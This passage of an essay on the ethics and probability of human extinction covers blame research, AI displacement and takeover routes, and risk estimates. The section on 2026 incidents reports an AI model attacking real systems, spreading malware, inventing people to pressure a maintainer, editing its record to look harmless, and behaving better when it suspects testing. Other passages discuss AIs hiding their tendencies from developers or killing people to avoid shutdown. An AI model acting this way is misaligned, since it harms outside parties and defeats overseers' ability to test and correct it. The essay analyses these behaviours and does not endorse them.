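For the most harmful action possible, a human scores 0.37 if the harm seems wholly unintentional and 0.96 if it seems fully intentional. A machine scores 0.53 and 0.91. People therefore judged machines more by results and humans more by intentions. When Zhang and colleagues described the machine as better able to plan and act, people judged it more as they would a human. Describing it as able to feel did not have this effect.

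These patterns may not hold for extinction. Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, found that intention predicted blame less strongly when the outcome was severe, and no outcome in these experiments was as severe as the death of everyone.

### Evidence or bias?

The river experiment is the best evidence that blame distorts people's judgement, because the participants got a sum wrong, but they had to estimate the amount. If an asteroid kills everyone, everyone knows the death toll, and it is the same whether or not someone steered the asteroid. Blame could still make people overestimate how much the victims suffered or how good the lost future would have been.

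Brown's results are easier to reconcile with a real moral difference. People could in principle have prevented the crime, carelessness and growth, and it can be reasonable to take preventable losses more seriously. Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting (2024) ran an online experiment with 3,031 people. As their title, *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events*, indicates, telling people that humans had contributed to past harm can help to prevent more of it. In a survey of 1,409 American adults reported in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* (Petrova, 2026), people who expected humans to cause the end of the world took global risks more seriously, while those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme preventive measures. Petrova notes that the survey cannot show that these beliefs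 caused the responses.

Preventability does not fully explain the difference, however. Governments can deflect some natural asteroids, and people often can't foresee or stop an accident with a human cause. The preference for lightning over power lines suggests that some people would judge such an accident more harshly anyway.

Both explanations may be partly right. Someone who thinks it worse to exterminate a species than to let it die out may be right that extermination is a greater wrong, yet still overestimate the loss. The experiments therefore give more reason to doubt that murder victims lose more than accident victims than to doubt that murder is wrong. People have other reasons to think murder is wrong, such as the victims' rights, which don't depend on estimating the damage.

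Ames worries that governments which overestimate deliberate harm will spend too much on fighting terrorism and too little on problems such as global warming. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, make a similar argument about extinction. They think films about Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* series, draw worry away from climate change, which has no villain. The concern is reasonable, but they offer no survey data and do not estimate how likely either threat is. Even if the films make people worry more about AI, people could still be worrying too little about it.

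### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations with stories about the unstoppable, neglected and steered asteroids, changed so that each asteroid kills most of humanity rather than everyone. In a fourth story, engineers would accidentally steer the asteroid towards the Earth because of a fault that nobody could have detected. Each participant would read one story, see the same list of losses for a few seconds, estimate the total, and rate separately how serious the event was and how wrongly anyone had acted.

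The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies. The middle columns compare the event's seriousness with that of the unstoppable asteroid.

| What people respond to | Neglected | Steered by accident | Steered on purpose | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventability | More serious | Same | More serious | Accurate |
| Violation of the victims' rights | Same, unless neglect counts as a violation | Same | More serious | Accurate |
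| A liking for natural causes | Same | More serious | More serious | Accurate |
| Blame that inflates the damage | More serious | Same | More serious | Too high wherever someone is to blame |

Explanations based on preventability and on blame predict the same ratings of seriousness, so only the estimated losses can distinguish between them. As a further check, half the participants could choose a punishment before estimating the losses. If people exaggerate damage to justify punishing someone, they may exaggerate less once they have chosen the punishment.

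Researchers could study extinction itself by combining the four causes with Schubert's comparison between killing 80% of people and killing everyone. An attack might make extinction seem uniquely bad to more people, because the attackers would have succeeded in ending humanity. Or it might have the opposite effect, by drawing even more attention to the immediate victims. If 23% find extinction uniquely bad when the asteroid is unstoppable, researchers would need about 320 usable answers per story for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of ten percentage points. Another version could replace the group with an AI and vary how capable of planning it seems.

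## Artificial intelligence: displacement, attack and responsibility

It is easy to say whether anyone wanted the victims dead when a group steers an asteroid towards the Earth, or when one drifts in unaided. It is harder with artificial intelligence, because people who fear that AI could end humanity have at least three routes in mind:

- Displacement: AI outcompetes people in work, government and war until people can no longer get what they need to live.
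- Attack: an AI kills people because they could interfere with it.
- Side effect: an AI pursues some other goal, and people do not survive the result.

Estimates of each route's probability vary enormously, but we don't need to settle them to ask what kind of cause each route would be.

### Selection among machines

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the most detailed evolutionary argument for displacement in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes, and adds a claim about what selection usually produces.

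1. Variation: companies, armies and individuals adapt AI to different purposes, so AI agents differ in their abilities, goals and constraints.
2. Inheritance: developers build new versions from older code, data and designs, and AIs may also imitate one another.
3. Differential spread: people copy the AIs that work well and abandon the rest, much as they abandoned the web browser Internet Explorer for Chrome.
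4. Selection for selfish traits: AIs that gain influence at people's expense will tend to spread further than AIs that hold back.

"Selfish" describes only behaviour here. The lancet liver fluke makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow them both, but the fluke has no ill will towards the ant. Hendrycks would often call an AI selfish in the same sense if it took a worker's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of AI managers that lay off thousands of people.

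Suppose that some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs only not to get caught. Hendrycks expects the looser rule to win, because an agent that can break the law when it pays has more options. The Price equation, which he cites as the general mathematics of selection, shows how fast this could happen:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Let z be 1 for an agent with the loose rule and 0 for one with the strict rule, so that the average z̄ is the share of loose agents. Each agent leaves w copies, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term gives the effect of selection, and the second gives the effect of changes made in copying. If 10 out of 100 agents are loose, companies make 20% more copies of each loose agent than of each strict one, and every copy is exact, the loose share rises from 10% to about 11.8% in one generation. After 12 generations it is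 about half. A human generation takes decades, but Hendrycks thinks several generations of AI could pass within minutes.

The same competition would lead people to hand over decisions to AIs. When an AI's work has needed no correction for months, a company can save money by no longer checking it. Later the company gives the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose business to competitors that do this. Hendrycks concludes that it would not be enough for some developers to build considerate AIs, because ruthless AIs would outcompete them. He accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent this by ending the competition.

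### Breeding or wild selection

Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Yet breeders have produced many gentle breeds by not breeding from dogs that bite. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this comparison against Hendrycks. They think he starts with a broad sense of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection in the wild. Mill found a similar shift in meaning in arguments about what is natural.

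Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. AI development is less Darwinian than life in the wild because engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, companies borrow ideas from their rivals, and a new design can replace an old one wholesale. Most importantly, people decide which AIs to copy, so GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with other language models.

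Developers could use this control to change either term of the Price equation, by making fewer copies of the loose agents or by retraining the copies. In the example above, the loose share would fall if developers retrained more than a sixth of the loose copies in each generation. But they would have to recognize those copies and want to change them.

Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army may want lethal AI just as some breeders want aggressive dogs. An AI might also work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its real tendencies. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They are right, but a selfish trait that first arose by accident in training could still spread if developers could not detect it.

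They also agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AIs "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power. Blind selection could then take over and gravely endanger human societies.

The comparison with breeding answers the claim that AIs will become selfish better than it answers the fear of displacement. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 but only about three million by 1960, because people bought tractors and lorries, which were not selfish and did exactly what their owners wanted. Horses survived largely because people enjoyed keeping them. Perfectly obedient AIs could likewise make human workers unnecessary.

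### Losing the means to live

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to seize power. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they cannot work without people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a destructive ideology needs living believers, which limits the harm it can do.

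If AI did the work instead, these limits would weaken. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to protect their remaining jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps living on dividends or state benefits, but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford necessities even though the economy is booming. Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds five people, who can together pay $1,000 a year for the food. If a data centre operator would pay $5,000 a year to cover the land with solar panels, the owner will make more money from the panels, and the five people will go hungry even though neither the owner nor the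 operator wishes them harm.

This is close to what happens to the native snails when newcomers graze their algae. Two species of snail can coexist if they use sufficiently different resources, but people and machines both need land, energy and raw materials, although machines do not need food.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes human extinction as a plausible result, but the step from powerlessness to extinction is the weakest part of its argument. A tiny fraction of a very rich economy's output would be enough to feed everyone, and people who still had votes or owned stock could demand it. If they had lost both, some could still farm or fish in places that were useless to machines. Displacement alone would probably leave survivors, because competitors gain almost nothing by removing their last few rivals. Extinction would require the machines' economy to make the whole planet uninhabitable,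 or someone to drive the survivors off their last land by force.

Critics also question whether the process would get that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could instead lead to strikes, sabotage or a change of government before AI could run the economy alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make such resistance harder by giving states far more influence over what people think and do. The outcome would therefore depend largely on whether people lost their jobs before or after states gained that influence.

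Another objection is that people with loyal AIs could rely on them for warnings and advice. Kulveit and colleagues reply that it isn't enough for each AI to do what its owner wants, because owners who insist on keeping humans involved will lose out to owners who don't. Loyal AIs might still help people agree on rules that bind everyone, but nobody knows whether they would do this faster than competition eroded people's power.

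Displacement works by competition, but companies and governments would bring it about in pursuit of profit or security. The resulting extinction would be a side effect, like one that sailors cause by bringing rats to an island. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents. People can still be to blame for harm they did not intend. Executives who knew that people would starve and carried on anyway would be accepting those deaths as a consequence, as a whaling captain can accept the loss of a species.

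### Attack and side effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a much faster end. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers cannot write goals directly into an AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the AI performs well, and this may leave it with drives that nobody intended. They compare this to human evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, after which people invented sweeteners that contain no energy.

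Suppose such an AI becomes far more capable than any human. Whatever its goals are, it will probably achieve more of them if it has more energy and materials and if nobody switches it off. AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. It leads to both of the remaining routes. On the side-effect route, the AI has no hostility toward people but builds so many power plants and factories that the Earth becomes too hot for them. On the attack route, the AI kills people because they might shut it down or build a rival AI with different goals.

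In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, but thinks instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation. A system could plan brilliantly when asked and have no lasting goals of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training AIs to succeed at long, difficult tasks will also train them to pursue goals persistently. They are probably right that it produces some persistence, but persistence at an assigned task is much less than a lasting wish to control the world.

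An AI that killed people only to prevent interference could do so without hating them, and it might not need to kill them all. The test for whaling captains, whether they would hunt down a distant group of survivors at a loss, applies here too. An AI that needed only a week without interference could ignore a few people on a remote island, since they could hardly build a rival in that time. If it needed to be certain that nobody would ever interfere, it would have a reason to search for them. That would be extermination, because the AI would be aiming at everyone's death as a means to its goal.

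| Route | Why people die | What happens to the last survivors | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Others outbid them for land, energy and food | Nobody searches for them | Side effect, through competition |
| Attack | An AI kills them to prevent interference | The AI searches for them if they might ever interfere | Extermination, if the AI aims to leave nobody alive |
| Side effect | An AI's projects make the Earth uninhabitable | They die if no refuge remains | Side effect |

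Selection and displacement could each lead to deliberate attack. If selection favoured AIs that resisted being switched off, it might produce an AI that attacked anyone who tried. Displacement could put AIs in charge of the power stations and armies that an attacker would need. People who were losing their land as a side effect might also fight back, giving an AI a reason to attack them, much as the seizure of land in Tasmania led to war.

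### An attacker or a natural disaster?

Human attackers usually pursue a goal, intend harm and are moral agents, meaning they can act on moral reasons and be blamed for failing to. We need to consider these three traits separately to decide whether an AI would be more like a murderer, whom we blame, or an asteroid, which we don't.

Pursuing a goal, intending harm and being a moral agent are three separate features. A chess program pursues a goal, at least in the sense that it selects moves that lead to a win, but it intends no harm. A tiger that stalks a villager pursues a goal and means to kill, but nobody thinks it has done wrong. A murderer has all three features. An AI that overheated the planet while building factories would be pursuing a goal without intending anyone's death, even if it foresaw every death. An AI that killed people to stop them interfering would intend harm. Neither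 behaviour would show whether the AI was a moral agent.

Today's AI systems can write a competent essay on why murder is wrong, but being able to state a moral reason is different from being able to act on it. In *Moral Zombies* (2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argued that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they feel nothing, and so cannot understand what it means to hurt someone. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that even a machine without a mind could be a source of moral good or evil. In their view, we could hold it accountable by modifying or deleting it, without holding it responsible as we would a person.

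Floridi and Sanders's machine is more like a man-eating tiger than a murderer. Villagers may shoot the tiger, and would be foolish to wait it out like bad weather, but it makes no sense to resent it. Nor would it make sense to resent an AI that could not respond to moral reasons, but one that could and killed people anyway would be a murderer, whatever it was made of.

People could justifiably defend themselves in either case. If the AI had no interests, switching it off would need no more justification than blowing up an asteroid. If it had interests but was not to blame, it would be like the innocent person in Nozick's example who falls down a well. Thomson and McMahan disagree about whether self-defence justifies killing that person, but both could accept that saving everyone on Earth justifies destroying one innocent machine.

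### Reading the aims of real systems

Several incidents in 2026 let researchers study what AI systems aim at when they do harm. All occurred during cybersecurity tests, in which an AI typically has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model called Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

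In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion only about 1% of the time.

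Researchers can make an AI repeat a decision with one fact changed, which no court can do with a whaling captain. They returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. Acknowledgment that the internet might be real rose from about 11% of reruns to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It gave up its original way of uploading the software only when a message stated outright that the system was live. Reminding the model which targets were allowed stopped it in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more steps since.

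Anthropic concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no attempts to hide their actions and no goals beyond the assigned task. One of the other models stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but it usually continued when researchers reran that part of the test.

Mythos 5 did conceal its actions in a separate test in July 2026. *Incident Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic's own study, reports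 that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

The institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October, alongside a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). For the technical report, the researchers reran the attack in a simulation and edited the notes that the model used to keep track of its work. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every rerun with all 16 statements, though when asked separately, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 reruns.

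Järviniemi and colleagues think that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably because its training had favoured conclusions that let it finish its task. Every invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated rather than real.

These results help to separate what the model intended from what it merely risked. It deceived the maintainer to complete the task, so the deception was intended. Nothing suggests that the maintainer's suffering was a goal. Any harm was closer to an accepted side effect or a known risk, but it is difficult to say which, because the model's answers about the harm didn't match its actions. In a person, this mismatch might be self-deception, but Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that an AI's training may have shaped its answers to direct questions more successfully than its conduct during long tasks.

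The incidents support one part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that an AI can harm people in pursuit of a goal without any ill will towards them. They do not show that any AI wants to be rid of humanity or has lasting goals of its own. Testers had told the models to hack something and switched off the usual safeguards, and the models kept working on the exercises they were given. Trying to deceive one programmer also requires far less capability than killing everyone would.

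Later models did better. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Boudry and Friederich could cite this as successful breeding. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to recognize that researchers were testing them, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether developers had produced better-behaved models or models that behave better when they suspect a test.

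### The responsibility gap

If an AI that killed people was not a moral agent, responsibility might lie with someone else or with nobody. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the second possibility in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because they can control it and predict what it will do. But a machine that learns from experience may do things that neither could have predicted. It would then be unfair to blame them, and there would be no point in blaming the machine instead.

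Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon decides to bomb soldiers who have surrendered. Neither the programmers nor the commanding officer chose the target, and the programmers may have warned the army that the weapon was unpredictable. No one can punish the weapon, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, since someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

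People can be responsible for an outcome that they could no longer control when it happened. A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is still responsible for hitting a pedestrian, because they chose to drive drunk, even if they could not have known whom they would hit. In the same way, developers who knew that an AI might kill people, and released it without a good enough reason, would be responsible for the deaths even if they could not have predicted how it would kill. English law is even stricter about dangerous animals. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species, such as the tiger, is generally liable for the damage it does, even if the keeper was careful.

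The leading developers could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement, organized by Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Since the incidents of 2026, they have also known that a model can continue an attack despite strong evidence that its victims are real.

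Many developers would reply that they have a good enough reason, because if they stopped, less careful companies would build the same thing. A whaler could say the same about killing the last whale. The defence is stronger if the developer actually reduces the danger, for example by sharing safety research or supporting limits that apply to everyone, but it is weak if each company uses the others as an excuse to go faster. Even if the defence failed, the developers would be guilty of recklessness rather than murder, since they would not have wanted anyone dead.

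The UK institute's test shows how people can accept responsibility for something they did not predict. Its staff had not expected an agent to invent people and put pressure on a stranger. But they had chosen to allow internet access and switch off safeguards, and the institute admitted that it had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as the models improved. It was possible to work out what the testers should have done differently without first deciding whether Mythos 5 was a moral agent.

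Responsibility is harder to assign for displacement than for an attack. If thousands of companies each replaced a few hundred workers, no single company would have put humanity out of work, just as no single whaling captain wiped out the whales. Governments would be the obvious choice to hold responsible, because they could tax AI companies or guarantee everyone an income. But by the time the damage was clear, governments might no longer depend on the people who wanted to hold them to account.

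Blaming AI developers after human extinction would be useless, because everyone would be dead. Britain requires most people who want to keep a tiger to get a licence first, and the local council can refuse if the cage is not secure. A similar rule for the most dangerous AI systems would make developers answer for the risk beforehand.

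## Estimating the risk: hazards without aims and adversaries with them

How strict the rules for AI should be depends partly on how likely extinction is. Even someone who thinks the cause of extinction is morally irrelevant needs to consider the cause when estimating that probability, because an attacker, unlike an asteroid, may respond to people building a shelter by looking for it.

### A record of 200,000 years

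Human extinction has never happened, so we cannot estimate its rate by counting past cases. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, instead used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is m, the chance of surviving for T years is exp(−mT). Our species would have had only a 10% chance of lasting this long if m were 1 in 87,000, and about a one in a million chance if m were 1 in 14,000.

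"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 1 in 870 a century, and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had about a 10% chance of surviving its first 200,000 years. This is not the probability that the risk is that high, which also depends on how plausible a high risk seemed before considering the survival record.

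"Natural" here covers catastrophes and competition from other species, including hazards nobody has thought of, because our ancestors survived those too. The main assumption is that the natural risk today is no higher than its past average. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the limit from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000. But that longer record belongs to a group of human species, and all except ours have died out.

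Critics object that only survivors can do this calculation. If a species died out after 5,000 years, none of its members are alive to do it, so any species that can work out its own age may find a long record of survival, however rare such survival is.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk were high, survivors would usually have a short history. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years and takes a million to develop science. Nearly all such species die out first, but the few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would not find 200,000 years of history. In the simplest model, where science is equally likely to arise at any time, this kind of bias raises the limit from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000.

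The reply fails if science cannot arise before a species is about 200,000 years old, because scientists would then always find a long record of survival, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a long delay is implausible, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Art is not science, however, and evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival is more convincing. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth only about once in six million years, and fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has a yearly extinction risk of less than 1 in 500,000.

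### Dangers our ancestors did not face

This record is no guide to the risk from new kinds of agent. Suppose a Neanderthal had done the same calculation just before modern humans settled in Europe, when her kind had survived for 350,000 years. She would have concluded that the yearly risk of extinction was unlikely to exceed 1 in 150,000, or 3% over the next 5,000 years. The Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years. If modern humans contributed to this, by competition or violence, her calculation failed because her ancestors had never faced them.

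We could apply the formula to new dangers, but their records are too short to be reassuring. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the same standard, that record makes a yearly risk unlikely only if it is above about 1 in 35. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that, on this estimate, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would be more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. Kennedy was guessing, but nothing in the previous 200,000 years could show that his guess was too high. We have no record at all for AI systems far more capable than today's.

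New conditions can also make old hazards worse. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes, cites a warning by the risk researcher Seth Baum that the natural limit does not account for how fragile modern civilization is. A disease that would once have stayed in one valley can now travel by plane. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this, but calculate that modern conditions would have to make natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous for it to pose a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000. Most of that risk would then come from human activity.

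### Ten refuges

Suppose humanity's survival depends on ten refuges, any one of which has enough people to rebuild the population. A disaster has a 90% chance of destroying each refuge, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Now suppose that an attacker has the same odds but returns to the survivors twice more. A refuge withstands all three attacks with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. The chance that the attacker destroys all ten is therefore 0.999¹⁰, or 99%. Building more refuges helps much less against the attacker than against the disaster:

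| Number of refuges | Chance that one disaster destroys them all | Chance that three attacks destroy them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 99% |
| 20 | 12% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 37% |

Assuming that refuges fail independently is optimistic for disasters, since dust that blocked the sun would ruin harvests at all of them at once. The odds may also change between attacks. An attacker can learn from failure, but it can also run out of weapons or give up, as organizers of eradication campaigns have done, and survivors can move.

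The 99% figure also depends on somebody attacking. If the disaster has a 2% chance of happening this century and the attack has a 0.2% chance, the disaster is more than three times as likely to cause extinction. Hardly anyone has a motive to kill everybody. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins expect groups willing to cause even a global catastrophe to be rare, although they mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out nerve agent attacks.

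People can also influence an agent in ways they cannot influence a volcano. Governments can threaten to retaliate, or offer the agent something it wants more than victory. Threats are unlikely to deter a cult that welcomes the end of the world. With AI, developers can also try to build a system that has no motive to attack, but their methods for doing this are still unreliable.

### Putting odds on an attacker

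US agencies have often estimated the risk of terrorism with the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage it would do. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that such methods can be a poor guide to spending on defence.

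Suppose terrorists are certain to attack one of two dams, and the failure of either would kill 1,000 people. An attack would have an 80% chance of succeeding at dam A and a 50% chance at dam B, and analysts think there is a 90% chance that the terrorists will choose A. The government can afford to lower the chance of success either to 10% at A alone or to 30% at both dams.

| Spending | Expected deaths if the terrorists' odds of choosing A stay at 90% | Expected deaths if they choose the weaker dam |
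|---|---|---|
| None | 770 | 800 |
| Everything on A | 140 | 500 |
| Shared between the dams | 300 | 300 |

It would be better to protect both dams, because terrorists who notice new defences at A will attack B. Analysts who treat the 90% as fixed will instead recommend spending everything on A. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's preferred alternative, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

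Also in 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council criticized the Department of Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism on similar grounds. The department had asked experts how likely terrorists were to make each choice, much as an engineer might estimate how often a valve fails. The committee wanted analysts to work out the terrorists' choices from their goals and the defences they would face. A later National Academies review cited Cox when it warned the department about pitfalls in using risk analysis tools.

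Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), arguing that no single method was likely to be enough in such a new field. Their argument is reasonable, because analysts can predict an attacker's best response only if they know the attacker's goals and information, and real terrorists make mistakes. Analysts who are unsure which attacker they face still need probabilities, but the probability of an attack on each target may change when the defences change.

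The formula is still popular. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reviewed more than 60 works on terrorism risk and found that the field mostly defines risk by the same three factors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also applies these factors to AI, and discusses AI as a source of threat in terms of capability, intent and control.

### What an AI would need

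In 2025 a team at RAND, an American policy research organization, studied whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are numerous, adaptable and scattered. They considered how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that extinction would be very hard but not impossible to cause.

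None of their scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- It would have to make extinction its objective.
- It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
- It would have to keep operating without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society began to collapse.

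Finally, the attacker must be persistent enough to return to the refuges. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

An AI that could gain control of physical systems would probably also be good at persuasion and concealment, so the four requirements are probably not independent. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000, but the real chance could be much higher. The study does not show how likely an AI is to want extinction. Its finding about accidents applies only to the scenarios the team examined, and does not rule out that an AI pursuing some other goal could overheat the planet with its factories.

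### What the surveys count

Many published estimates of the risk from AI come from surveys, which often count other outcomes along with extinction. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some people gave very large figures. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached took part in the survey, and they may not be typical.

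AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that similar wordings also produced a median of 5%, except for one that produced 10%. That version asked about extinction or disempowerment resulting from people's inability to control AI, which cannot be more likely than AI causing such an outcome in any way. Different researchers answered each version, so no one was necessarily inconsistent, but mentioning loss of control may have made disaster easier to imagine.

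The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked about population loss rather than loss of power. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The organizers' *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave a median of 1%.

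A newer panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes, considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. It asked separately about one "directly caused by AI". These questions would classify some imagined futures very differently:

| Future | Extinction or similar disempowerment (2023 survey) | Population below 5,000 (tournament) | More than 10% dead, directly because of AI (new panel) |
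|---|---|---|---|
| AIs run the world forever and keep people comfortable but powerless | Probably counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| An AI attack leaves 4,000 people, who later rebuild | Probably doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| Terrorists use an AI's advice to kill a fifth of humanity | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Unclear |
| Companies replace workers with AI until everyone starves | Counts | Counts | Unclear |

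One person can give very different estimates for different outcomes. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the development of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in that time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes only the second of these figures in its list of expert estimates, though it warns that experts mean different things by "doom" and often leave out the timeframe. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) makes a similar point about the meaning of "doom".

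The format of the answer also affects the estimate. Members of the public gave a median chance of extinction by 2100 of 5% when they answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds of one in some number. People find it hard to think about very small probabilities, so we should not read much into the difference between, say, 3% and 5%.

Open-ended questions measure researchers' main worries rather than their probability estimates. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers said what worried them most about AI. The rest of the title is "Our survey suggests not", but a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about harms that seem nearly certain.

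### The newest estimates

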